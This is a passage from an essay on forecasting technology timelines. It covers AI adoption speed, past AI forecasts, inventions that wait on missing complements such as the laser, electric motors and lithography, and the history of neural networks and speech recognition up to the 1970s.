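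In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that advanced AI is transformative and that human and organizational change will limit how fast it transforms society more than technical progress will.

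This view is about how fast society absorbs a capability, so someone can accept all of it and still expect the capability itself to arrive soon. It is also more reassuring about jobs than about misuse. A hospital that adopts AI has to retrain staff, satisfy regulators and rearrange its work, but a criminal who uses AI to break into the hospital's computers does not have to do any of this. Kapoor and colleagues do not treat slow adoption as a reason to relax, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

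### AI's record of promises

AI researchers have promised human-level machines since the 1950s, and the machines did not arrive on time. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the arrival of an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. People who make the overpromising argument conclude that forecasters today should expect AI to achieve less, and to take longer, than current forecasts suggest.

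Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that the record of AI forecasts was not as bad as its reputation. Hype about human-level AI was worst from 1956 to about 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. A second wave of hype in the early 1980s was about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, and 42% expected it to take more than 50.

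It is also doubtful whether some of the famous promises were ever made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and the article was careless and gave Alan Turing's first name as "Ronald". Funk and Smith still used the quotation in their 2021 timeline of failed prophecies. The overpromising argument therefore rests mainly on one group of optimists in one period. Their record is a reason to distrust confident dates from a young field's founders, but a weak reason to discount every AI forecast made since.

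A newer form of the argument blames the design of current systems. *Understanding the LLM Bubble*, published in American Affairs in February 2026, described large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as "nothing more than statistical pattern matchers". It said that they cannot think, that their errors are a structural problem with no solution, and that they could not become significantly better at solving problems in the near term.

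Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the 18 months to October 2026 and found that most forecasters had made the opposite mistake of underestimating progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a little. One of the measures is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate, here 80%.

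| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
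| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | Apparently in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years |

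Todd gives two reasons why his early forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a system that fails 96 times out of 100 may be improving fast.

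These results are evidence against the claim that language models had hit a structural wall, but weaker evidence for a general lesson about forecasting. The six rows are not independent tests, because one fast trend would make most of the forecasts miss in the same direction. Todd was also grading himself, though he reports his misses. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

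The boldest forecasts still failed. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI, and by August only one of the five it had settled had come true. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored AI 2027, their own scenario of very rapid progress. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Discounting every forecast equally for hype would therefore have improved these forecasts but made the superforecasters' worse. Todd's rule of thumb is to read "six months" from a company leader as six to eighteen months, which is accurate enough for someone preparing for a danger.

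Mathematics was the biggest surprise. Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the breakthrough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty by the end of 2027. He thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. This was a sensible use of Dreyfus's point, since success on test problems need not lead to discovery, though in mathematics it did.

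## The view that missing complements decide

Proponents of the timing view and the sceptical view both treat a run of failures as evidence about an idea. A third group thinks a failure is weak evidence until someone knows which part failed, because one inadequate part can make a technology fail as badly as ten would.

### Inventions that wait for other inventions

The economist Nathan Rosenberg, in *Uncertainty and Technological Change* (1996), observed that an invention's impact often depends on another invention that may not exist yet. His best example is the laser. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs at first refused to apply for a patent on it because light had never been important to communications. The laser was of little use to a telephone company without optical fiber to carry its light, and the fiber of the early 1960s was too crude for telephone calls. The best transatlantic cable in 1966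 could carry 138 conversations at once. The first fiber-optic one, laid in 1988, could carry 40,000.

The lawyers had judged the laser alone, and on that basis they were right. Rosenberg is similarly lenient towards Thomas Watson, the president of IBM, who saw almost no market for computers in the late 1940s. The first electronic digital computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long. Few customers would have wanted one, and computers needed the transistor to become small, cheap and reliable enough to sell widely.

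An invention also creates demand for whatever it lacks. When electricity became cheap in the 1880s, people looked for ways to use it. An industry making aluminum with electric current soon developed, but a good electric motor for factories took much longer to develop.

In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electrification, the historian Thomas Hughes used the term "reverse salient" for the part that everyone is waiting for. The magazine strategy+business explains that this is a military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind and holds up the rest of the army. A passage quoted in Campbell's *Reverse Salients* describes one in Edison's early electricity supply, which worked efficiently only within a couple of kilometers of the generator. Other inventors' work on this problem led to alternating current, which can travel much further.

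Hughes found that such problems attracted so many inventors that several often reached the same solution independently, according to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020). A bottleneck that everyone can see may therefore improve faster than its past record suggests.

But effort doesn't always bring quick results. For more than a hundred years the best rechargeable battery was lead-acid, which is heavy for the energy it holds and slow to charge. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), reporting on a study of bottlenecks in innovation, notes that batteries held back other technologies until the 1970s. Someone who correctly blamed the battery for the failure of an electric car in 1910 still wouldn't have known when to expect a better battery.

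### Why electric motors took forty years

A missing complement need not be an invention. Power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s, but electricity did little to raise productivity in American factories until the 1920s. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 article comparing the dynamo, an electric generator, with the computer. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes a passage in which he attributes the delay mainly to factories' slowness to electrify, because replacing equipment that still worked was unprofitable.

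In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) describes how electricity physically changed factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines. Many owners first used electricity in much the same way, with each motor turning a shorter shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Factories no longer needed heavy overhead shafts, so owners could build light, single-story buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. They could also alter one department without stopping the whole plant.

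The motor had been good enough for decades, but most factories lacked a new building. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that electricity's share of the power used in American manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. For about thirty years, factory output had grown by less than 1% a year relative to the labor and capital that went into it. In the 1920s, that rate rose to more than 5% a year, with faster growth in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

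David and Wright warn against giving electricity all the credit. Power became much cheaper from about 1914, and in the 1920s companies were willing to invest in new plants. War and then legislation also ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the 1920s real industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier. This encouraged employers to reorganize work and keep experienced staff. A forecaster in 1905 might well have seen that factories needed rebuilding, but could hardly have foreseen a world war that cut off the supply of cheap labor.

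The forty-year delay is also an average. Rosenberg, citing David, notes that the early adopters were mostly new industries building their first factories, such as makers of electrical machinery. They had no old buildings to write off, so they did not face the main obstacle. People who would misuse a dangerous capability may also have little to replace.

### A product with one weak part

The same idea can fail repeatedly and then work. Suppose a product has three parts and is only as good as the weakest. Two are already good enough. The third performs at one-sixteenth of the level needed, but its performance doubles every two years.

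| Year | Third part, as a share of what is needed | Result of a launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | Fails |
| 2 | 1/8 | Fails |
| 4 | 1/4 | Fails |
| 6 | 1/2 | Fails |
| 8 | 1 | Works |

Going from one-sixteenth to one takes four doublings, or eight years. Nobody has to improve the idea during that time, and improving either of the two good parts would achieve nothing.

A forecaster who knows only that four launches have failed might use Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule that adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of attempts, then divides the first total by the second. It gives a 50% chance of success before the first launch and about 17% before the fifth, so this forecaster is most pessimistic just before the product works. A second forecaster, who has measured the third part and its rate of improvement, could have predicted year 8 at the start.

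Some mistakes would change the second forecaster's prediction only slightly. If the third part starts at one thirty-second of what is needed, the product arrives only two years late. A mistake about the rate matters more. If each doubling takes three years, the wait is twelve years. Overlooking a second weak part can be worse still. If one of the "good" parts is really at a quarter of the required level and doubles every five years, the product works in year 10. If that part isn't improving, the product never works, however good the third part becomes.

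The weakest-part rule can also be too strict, because a surplus in one part sometimes makes up for a shortage in another. Suppose performance is the three parts multiplied together, and one of the good parts is twice as good as it needs to be. The technology then works in year 6, when the third part is still only half good enough. Erdil argues that AI developers can likewise make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power. A forecaster who insists that every part must be ready will predict success too late whenever such substitutions are possible.

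### New technologies, old technologies and their surroundings

The discussion so far has left out competition from older technology. Ron Adner of Dartmouth's Tuck School and Rahul Kapoor of the Wharton School (not Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*) study how fast new technologies replace old ones. They wanted to explain why inkjet printers quickly overtook dot-matrix printers, while high-definition television took decades to become standard.

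In *Right Tech, Wrong Time*, Kapoor and Adner (2016) look at the ecosystems of the old and new technologies, meaning the components that go into each technology and the complements that its users need. They derive four outcomes from whether the new technology's ecosystem is ready and whether ecosystem improvements can still extend the old technology's life.

| Is the new technology's ecosystem ready? | Can the old technology still improve much? | Predicted replacement |
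|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Fast |
| Yes | Yes | Gradual, with both in use for a long time |
| No | No | Little change at first, then fast |
| No | Yes | Very slow |

They call the fast case creative destruction and the very slow one robust resilience. The third row is the most dangerous for a forecaster. The old technology seems resilient there, but only because the new one still lacks a complement, and it collapses quickly once the complement arrives. Until then, sales figures would look much the same in the third and fourth rows.

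The second column matters because old technologies often improve when a rival appears. Rosenberg's example is the wooden sailing ship, which made some of its greatest advances between 1850 and 1880, just after iron steamships arrived. Better hulls carried more cargo at higher speed, and new machinery cut the crew by two-thirds. Rosenberg acknowledges that the timing may have been a coincidence.

Adner and Kapoor tested the framework on semiconductor lithography, which prints circuits on chips by projecting a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The industry had introduced ten lithography technologies over about forty years, some of which spread quickly and others slowly. Studying a single industry kept many other influences roughly constant. Kapoor told the business journal Knowledge at Wharton that the fieldwork took almost two years and included interviews with about thirty industry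 experts. The researchers also collected data on the technologies, firms and markets, and compared each technology's ecosystem with the ecosystem of the technology already in use.

Every new technology performed better than the old one when it was introduced, so performance explained very little of the difference in how quickly the new technologies were adopted. The state of the two ecosystems explained much more. In one case, the new equipment was three or four times better, but a critical element that users needed was not ready. Kapoor compares this to buying the best camera in the world when the only film available is poor. In its roadmaps, the industry had predicted that new technologies would enter mainstream use in three to five years. Most took twice as long, and many were never widely adopted.

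This is better evidence than a collection of famous comebacks, because it includes slow technologies and failures. But with ten cases in four categories, each category has only two or three. The experts also knew how most of the contests had ended, so they could easily have remembered the winner's ecosystem as readier than it was.

The study also measured how quickly a market switched, not when a capability arrived. The better lithography machines existed while most chipmakers were still using the old ones. Improvements in the old technology can keep customers from switching for years, but they don't stop a small group from using the new one. The first column of the table therefore matters most to someone worried about misuse.

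### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) applied a similar argument to computing research. A hardware lottery occurs when a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Ideas that need different hardware or software can then look like bad ideas.

One of Hooker's examples is Charles Babbage, who designed a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s but never managed to build it because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Another is neural networks, which went decades without suitable chips. Hooker compares such cases with the opening of *Anna Karenina*, where happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. An idea needs every part in place to succeed, so it can fail for lack of any one of them.

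Hooker warns that chipmakers now increasingly design their products for the AI methods that already sell, which makes trying a different method more expensive. Her example is capsule networks, a design for recognizing images whose main operations run poorly on chips built for ordinary neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining the whole thing instead of writing it word by word. Chips are now better suited to transformers, the design behind most language models, so text diffusion could lose out to them even if it is the better method in the long run.

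This view weakens any argument that an AI method has been tried and shown to be inadequate. But defenders of any unsuccessful method can also use it as an excuse. Hooker concedes that it is hard to work out what would have happened on different hardware. Researchers can compare two methods at a scale so small that the choice of chip hardly matters, but this would miss advantages that appear only at large scale.

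The word "lottery" also overstates how random the outcome is. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence which chips companies build. It recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of hardware before the hardware is widely available, which would also give manufacturers a reason to make it. Researchers who take this advice are acting on a forecast about a complement.

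### Can anyone name the missing part in advance?

The obvious objection is that people identify the missing complement only after somebody has supplied it. Every revival follows some improvement, so a historian can always pick one and call it the missing complement. If a technology never returns, a believer can say that its complement is still missing. Used this way, the view is compatible with any outcome, so it can't predict whether a technology will return.

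Even with hindsight, people disagree about what was missing. *Two Kinds of Technology Change*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that movable type had to wait for cheap paper. The Chinese had used movable type four centuries before Gutenberg, but European books were still written on parchment, and a 150-page book took the skins of twelve sheep. With materials that expensive, printing saved little. A commenter replied that the missing part was a cheap way to cast durable metal letters, which was Gutenberg's own invention. Others pointed to the thousands of characters in Chinese, the water-powered mills that made paper cheaper, and the high cost of capital in China.

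People in the same discussion disagreed about Babbage. The essay says that for decades nobody wanted to pay for such a machine, while a commenter says, like Hooker, that nobody could make the gears. A forecaster in 1840 who accepted the essay's explanation would have watched the demand for calculation, while one who accepted the commenter's would have watched the precision of machine tools. Neither explanation would have pointed to electronics, which is how computers eventually arrived.

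A forecaster can also identify the right missing part and badly misjudge it. In 1940 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences considered whether a gas turbine, the basis of the jet engine, could power an aircraft. It reasonably identified weight as the problem, but calculated that a turbine would have to weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, against just over one pound for the piston engines of the day, and concluded that the idea was impractical. Rosenberg reports that within a year the British were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower, which made the committee's figure nearly forty times too high. Naming a specific bottleneck made the committee's conclusion sound more rigorous than a general doubt about jets, but didn't make it more accurate.

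Rosenberg doubts that people will become much better at foreseeing what new technologies will do. He would rather have institutions that resolve the uncertainty quickly than forecasters who try to predict the outcome. His evidence is a set of anecdotes about inventions chosen because they were among the most important of the twentieth century. The anecdotes show that successful inventions needed complements, but not how many failed inventions would have succeeded with the right ones.

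Kapoor is more hopeful. He argues that managers and investors can examine both ecosystems before they commit money, and that this would give them more realistic expectations than an industry roadmap. But he admits that the framework does not yet forecast as well as he would like. When he spoke to Knowledge at Wharton, he was starting a project on cars to test whether such models could predict accurately.

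Kapoor said that hybrids had spread faster than fully electric cars because drivers could use them without waiting for charging stations. Gasoline engines were also still improving. This puts electric cars in the framework's "very slow" row. Yet by 2024 electric cars and plug-in hybrids had reached the large market share that Funk did not foresee. Because the framework gives no number of years, it cannot settle whether that was slow for a technology first sold in the nineteenth century or fast for one with so few chargers in 2016.

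People have sometimes identified the missing parts early enough to profit from them. RCA and Ampex pioneered the videocassette recorder but gave up long before they had a product households could use. Matsushita and Sony saw that a mass market depended on longer recordings and lower costs. They knew from their own factories that they could achieve both, and made thousands of small improvements until they did. Like Kraut and Fish's list for the videophone, this case shows that a correct diagnosis is possible, but not how often forecasters make one.

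A forecaster can at least make a diagnosis testable by writing down the missing part, the level it has to reach and when it should reach it. If the part arrives and the technology still fails, the diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, as happened with the videophone after ISDN arrived.

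## Neural networks and speech recognition, 1958 to 2016

Neural networks and speech recognition both drew well-informed dismissals in 1969. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published a book on what one kind of neural network could not do, and John Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter asking why anyone was working on speech recognition. Both technologies later succeeded, and from about 2009 they advanced together because neural networks recognised speech much better than earlier methods. The people involved left good records, so we can ask what an informed observer could have known at each step about what the technologies still lacked.

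### The perceptron

A neural network is a collection of simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that pass signals to one another. Every connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A training procedure shows the network examples and adjusts the weights when the answer is wrong, so programmers do not write rules for the task.

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, invented the perceptron, the best-known early neural network. In the laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced a machine that would perceive and identify its surroundings "without any human training or control". The US Navy, which funded the work, publicised it that year. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes a headline that followed, "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt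 complained that the press had covered the story like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

The Mark I perceptron took in images through 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. The sensors fed 512 "association units", each connected to at most 40 sensors, and these fed eight output units. The first set of connections was fixed and the machine learned only by adjusting the second, so it counts as a single-layer network. KubeDojo's *The Perceptron's Fall*, a web history, reports that in a 1960 demonstration the machine learned 26 letters after about 40 showings of each.

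Rosenblatt also had a theorem that his training procedure would always find weights that did a task, if such weights existed. For some tasks they don't, and Minsky, who had been at school with Rosenblatt and quarrelled with him at conferences, began to ask which ones. Minsky told Olazaran that by 1965 perceptron researchers wanted money for bigger machines, although "they didn't seem to be going anywhere". In *One AI or Many?* (1988), Papert admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind *Perceptrons*, his book with Minsky, and that the two of them thought others were wasting money and effort.

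### What Minsky and Papert proved

The standard illustration of a single-layer network's limits is exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose an output unit receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, through weights *a* and *b*, and fires when the total exceeds a threshold *t*. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the unit must stay silent, so *t* is at least 0.
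- With only the first input on, the unit must fire, so *a* is greater than *t*.
- With only the second on, it must also fire, so *b* is greater than *t*.
- With both on, it must stay silent, so *a* + *b* is no greater than *t*.

The second and third conditions make *a* + *b* greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no weights will work, however long the training lasts.

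One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. The two inputs also connect directly to the output, each with a weight of 1, and the output fires when its total exceeds 0.5.

| First input | Second input | Hidden unit | Total at the output | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
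| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

Exclusive-or is the smallest case of parity, the question of whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. A perceptron can compute it if one association unit is connected to both inputs, since that unit can serve as the hidden unit. But Minsky and Papert (1969) proved in *Perceptrons* that computing parity for a picture of any size requires at least one association unit connected to every point. This defeats the purpose of a design that combines many small, local observations.

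Their other main example was connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each association unit takes input from only a small patch of the picture, and a long figure is in two pieces. A change at either end would join them, but making both changes would leave two pieces again. Say the perceptron scores the original figure −1 and classifies a figure as connected when its score is above 0. Each change alone must then raise the score by more than 1, say by 2. No association unit takes input from both ends, so the two changes together must raise the score by 4, to 3, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Other numbers lead to the same contradiction.

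Minsky and Papert pointed out that ordinary computer programs easily compute both parity and connectedness. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't see parity or connectedness either. Nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This was a fair defence of the perceptron as a model of human vision, but a weak one of it as a useful machine. Minsky and Papert's proofs were correct, but they didn't apply to later networks, which had more than one layer of adjustable weights.

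### What they guessed

Minsky and Papert had no theorem about these deeper networks. They offered "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

Neural network researchers already knew that hidden units could overcome some of the limits, but they did not know how to train them. When a single-layer network gives a wrong answer, it is easy to see which weights pushed the output the wrong way. A hidden unit has no correct answer of its own, so nobody could say how much it contributed to the error. Units at the time were also all-or-nothing, so a small change in a weight usually left the output exactly as it was, and researchers could not tell whether the change was an improvement.

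Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford worked on this for years. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". A group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) got stuck at the same point, and one of its leaders, Charles Rosen, recalled that "everybody was aware of that problem". By about 1966 Widrow had moved on to antennas that tune out interference, and SRI had moved on to a robot controlled by symbols and programmed rules. Widrow's training rule for a single layer was very successful in other fields. Engineers built it into modems and devices that cancel echoes on long-distance calls.

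This chronology weakens the popular story that the book ended neural network research, since two of the three main American groups had given up before it came out. The third, Rosenblatt's, was short of money. The Navy's research office could offer $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, could give a project hundreds of thousands or even millions, but it had chosen symbolic AI, the approach based on programmed rules. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971.

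Olazaran argues that the technical results didn't force researchers to abandon the whole approach, and that symbolic AI won partly because it had ARPA's backing and the advantage of the digital computer. The argument is persuasive for deeper networks, since neither Minsky and Papert's doubts nor Block's hopes about them rested on proof. But years of failed attempts were evidence that success was not close, and Widrow could see without any influence from rivals that work on antennas was going better.

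Many readers combined a proof about one-layer networks with a run of failures on two-layer networks, and wrongly concluded that neural networks in general would never work. Papert later wrote that people had read the book as proof that the approach had no future, when he and Minsky had shown "something much less than this".

An informed observer in 1969 could have known that neural networks lacked a training rule for hidden units and that such a rule would answer the exclusive-or objection, but not when anyone would find it.

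### Backpropagation and bank cheques

Backpropagation was the rule that eventually worked. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in *Nature* in 1986. They used units whose output rises smoothly instead of jumping from 0 to 1, so that a small change in any weight makes a small, calculable change in the error. The procedure works backwards from the output. Suppose the output is too high, and one hidden unit feeds it through a weight of 3 and another through a weight of 1. A small drop in the first unit's signal would reduce the output's total three times as much as the same drop in the second's, so the procedure attributes three times as much of the error to the first unit. Repeating this layer by layer gives a correction for every weight in the network.

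Backpropagation applies the chain rule, which students learn in their first calculus course. Engineers had used closely related calculations to plan flight paths in the early 1960s, so the missing training method more or less existed in another field by 1969. Paul Werbos described the method in a Harvard thesis in 1974.

When neural networks revived, Papert thought that people had "seriously exaggerated" the power of the new methods. He noted that one of the new networks had needed 2,232 repetitions to learn exclusive-or, and asked whether to admire it for learning at all or be struck by how laboriously it learned. The question was reasonable for that network, but how quickly a tiny network learns a toy problem is poor evidence of what a large one can do with a real problem.

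Better evidence came within a few years. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a network to read handwritten digits from US mail. Training used about 7,300 examples and took three days on a workstation. In 1998 LeCun, Léon Bottou, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner reported that banks were using a later system to read several million cheques a day. So by the 1990s neural networks had already succeeded commercially at a narrow job.

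Neural networks went out of fashion anyway. In the mid-1990s many researchers switched to support vector machines, which look for the widest gap between two categories. Training one always finds the best solution to the problem as stated, whereas backpropagation may settle on a poor one. Support vector machines also had fewer settings to adjust and did at least as well on the small datasets that most researchers had.

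Deeper networks should have been more powerful, but they were very hard to train. The smooth units of the time passed back at most a quarter of the error signal they received. With weights of about 1, a signal passed back through ten layers would shrink to at most about one millionth of its original size (0.25^10), so the early layers hardly learned.

By 2006 neural networks were a joke among programmers. The newsletter essay *Technology changes fast* describes a comic article from that December about a neural network expert whose only career options were professorships at different universities. An observer in 2006 had more reason for doubt than one in 1969, because the missing training rule had been available for twenty years and the main result was a machine for reading cheques.

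### Graphics chips and ImageNet

Neural networks also lacked computing power and data. The computing power came from graphics chips made for video games. A graphics chip computes the color of many thousands of points on a screen at once, so its makers design it to do a lot of simple arithmetic in parallel. Neural networks finally won Hooker's hardware lottery because training them is mostly the same kind of arithmetic.

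In 2007 the chipmaker NVIDIA released CUDA, software that made it much easier to program graphics chips for work other than graphics. Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng of Stanford tested these chips for training neural networks in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (2009). For large networks, a graphics chip was up to 70 times as fast as an ordinary dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million weights took about a day instead of several weeks.

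In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland came close to isolating the effect of computing power. They ran plain backpropagation, essentially the method of 1986, on graphics cards, with large networks and many slightly distorted copies of the training images. The network misread only 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, then a record. This was strong evidence that the old method had lacked computing power, at least for handwritten digits.

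The data came from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced in 2009. They gathered millions of pictures from the web and paid online workers to check what each one showed. From 2010 the project ran an annual competition with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each test picture, and its answer counted as wrong if none matched the label.

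| Year | Entry | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Best entry without a deep network | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 15.3% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet at the University of Toronto. Its 15.3% error rate was achieved with some extra training on other ImageNet pictures, but even without that training the rate was 16.4%. The network had 60 million adjustable weights in eight layers. It trained for five to six days on two gaming graphics cards that sold for about $500 each.

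AlexNet's design descended directly from LeCun's. The network that LeCun and colleagues described in 1998 had about 60,000 weights and learned from 60,000 images of digits. AlexNet had a thousand times as many weights and learned from twenty times as many images. It also used newer methods. Its units passed on positive signals at full strength, which reduced the shrinking problem, and random units were switched off during training to keep the network from just memorising the images. No one has a clean estimate of how much each change contributed. But Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested they could improve the results just by waiting for faster chips and more data, and results did improve that way over the next few years.

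*Technology changes fast* doubts that anyone outside a few academic fields could have rationally predicted the rise of neural networks. That seems right for 2006, when no one had yet measured what a large network would do on a fast chip, but less so for 2010. By then, anyone who followed the research could read that training had become up to 70 times faster and that a method from 1986, given enough computing power, had set a record in recognizing digits. These results showed that the old failures were no longer a good guide, though they did not guarantee success on photographs, which are far more varied than digits.

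### Pierce's letter

Speech recognition had an encouraging start. In 1952 Bell Labs built a machine that could recognise the ten spoken digits once engineers had adjusted it to the speaker's voice. By 1969 the best programs could recognise about 100 words in real time with 95% accuracy.

That October, John Pierce published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He was a senior research executive at Bell Labs and had chaired the committee whose 1966 report led the government to stop funding machine translation. In the letter's summary, reproduced in IEEE's slides on the field's history, *Speech Rec* (2021), Pierce wrote that general-purpose speech recognition "seems far away" and that the special-purpose kind was "severely limited". He suggested that people in the field ask themselves why they were working in it and what they could expect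 to accomplish.

The letter was much ruder. Three months after two astronauts walked on the moon, Pierce compared the field's appeal to that of "turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, or going to the moon", as quoted in KubeDojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*.

The letter contained a serious argument as well as insults. Furui (2015) summarises it in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, a Japanese article that borrows the letter's title. Pierce argued that people hear much less of what others say than they think, and fill in the rest from memory and expectation. On a noisy train, a native English speaker can follow a conversation that a fluent non-native speaker cannot. Pierce concluded that a machine could not transcribe general speech unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He also complained that the field had spent a great deal of money without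 producing any solid knowledge.

According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research. The work resumed a few years later under Fumitada Itakura, a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT. The field as a whole did not lose those years, because ARPA began funding speech recognition research on a larger scale in 1971.

### Harpy and the statistical methods

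ARPA's five-year programme cost about $15 million. It aimed for a system that could understand connected speech from several cooperative speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. The system had to process speech within a few times its duration, on a computer that could execute 100 million instructions a second. The researchers had no such computer in 1971, so the planners had allowed for better hardware from the start.

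One system, Harpy, met the goals in 1976. Bruce Lowerre built it in Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words and correctly interpreted about 95% of sentences from five speakers. Before processing any speech, it combined all the allowed sentences and their pronunciations into one large network of sounds. It then searched the network for the path that best matched the recording, dropping the least promising paths as it went.

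Harpy worked only because its users had to keep to an artificial grammar, which allowed an average of about 33 possible next words at any point in a sentence. It took about 80 seconds to process one second of speech on the laboratory's PDP-10 computer. A forecaster in 1976 could have calculated that if computers doubled in speed every two years, they would be 80 times faster in about 13 years, so Harpy would run in real time by about 1989. But users would still have had to keep to the artificial grammar on faster hardware. ARPA turned down a proposal for another five years of work.

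The way past the grammar came from statistics. In the 1970s James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM stopped trying to write down how people speak and estimated it from examples. Their systems looked for the words W that were most probable given the sound A. By Bayes' rule, these are the words that maximise

P(A | W) × P(W).

The first term is the probability of hearing that sound if the speaker said those words. Researchers estimated it from recordings using hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of short sounds and assign a probability to each move from one sound to the next. The second term is the probability of the words themselves. Researchers estimated it by counting word sequences in large amounts of text.

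Suppose a recording matches "wreck a nice beach" with a score of 0.6 and "recognise speech" with a score of 0.4, but "recognise speech" is a hundred times as common. The system multiplies each score by the phrase's relative frequency, which gives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 100 = 40, so it chooses "recognise speech" by about 67 to 1.

This directly answered Pierce, who was right that sound alone is not enough and that a listener has to guess from context. But a program can make that guess well enough to be useful by using a table of how often one word follows two others, even though the table contains no intelligence and very little knowledge of English.

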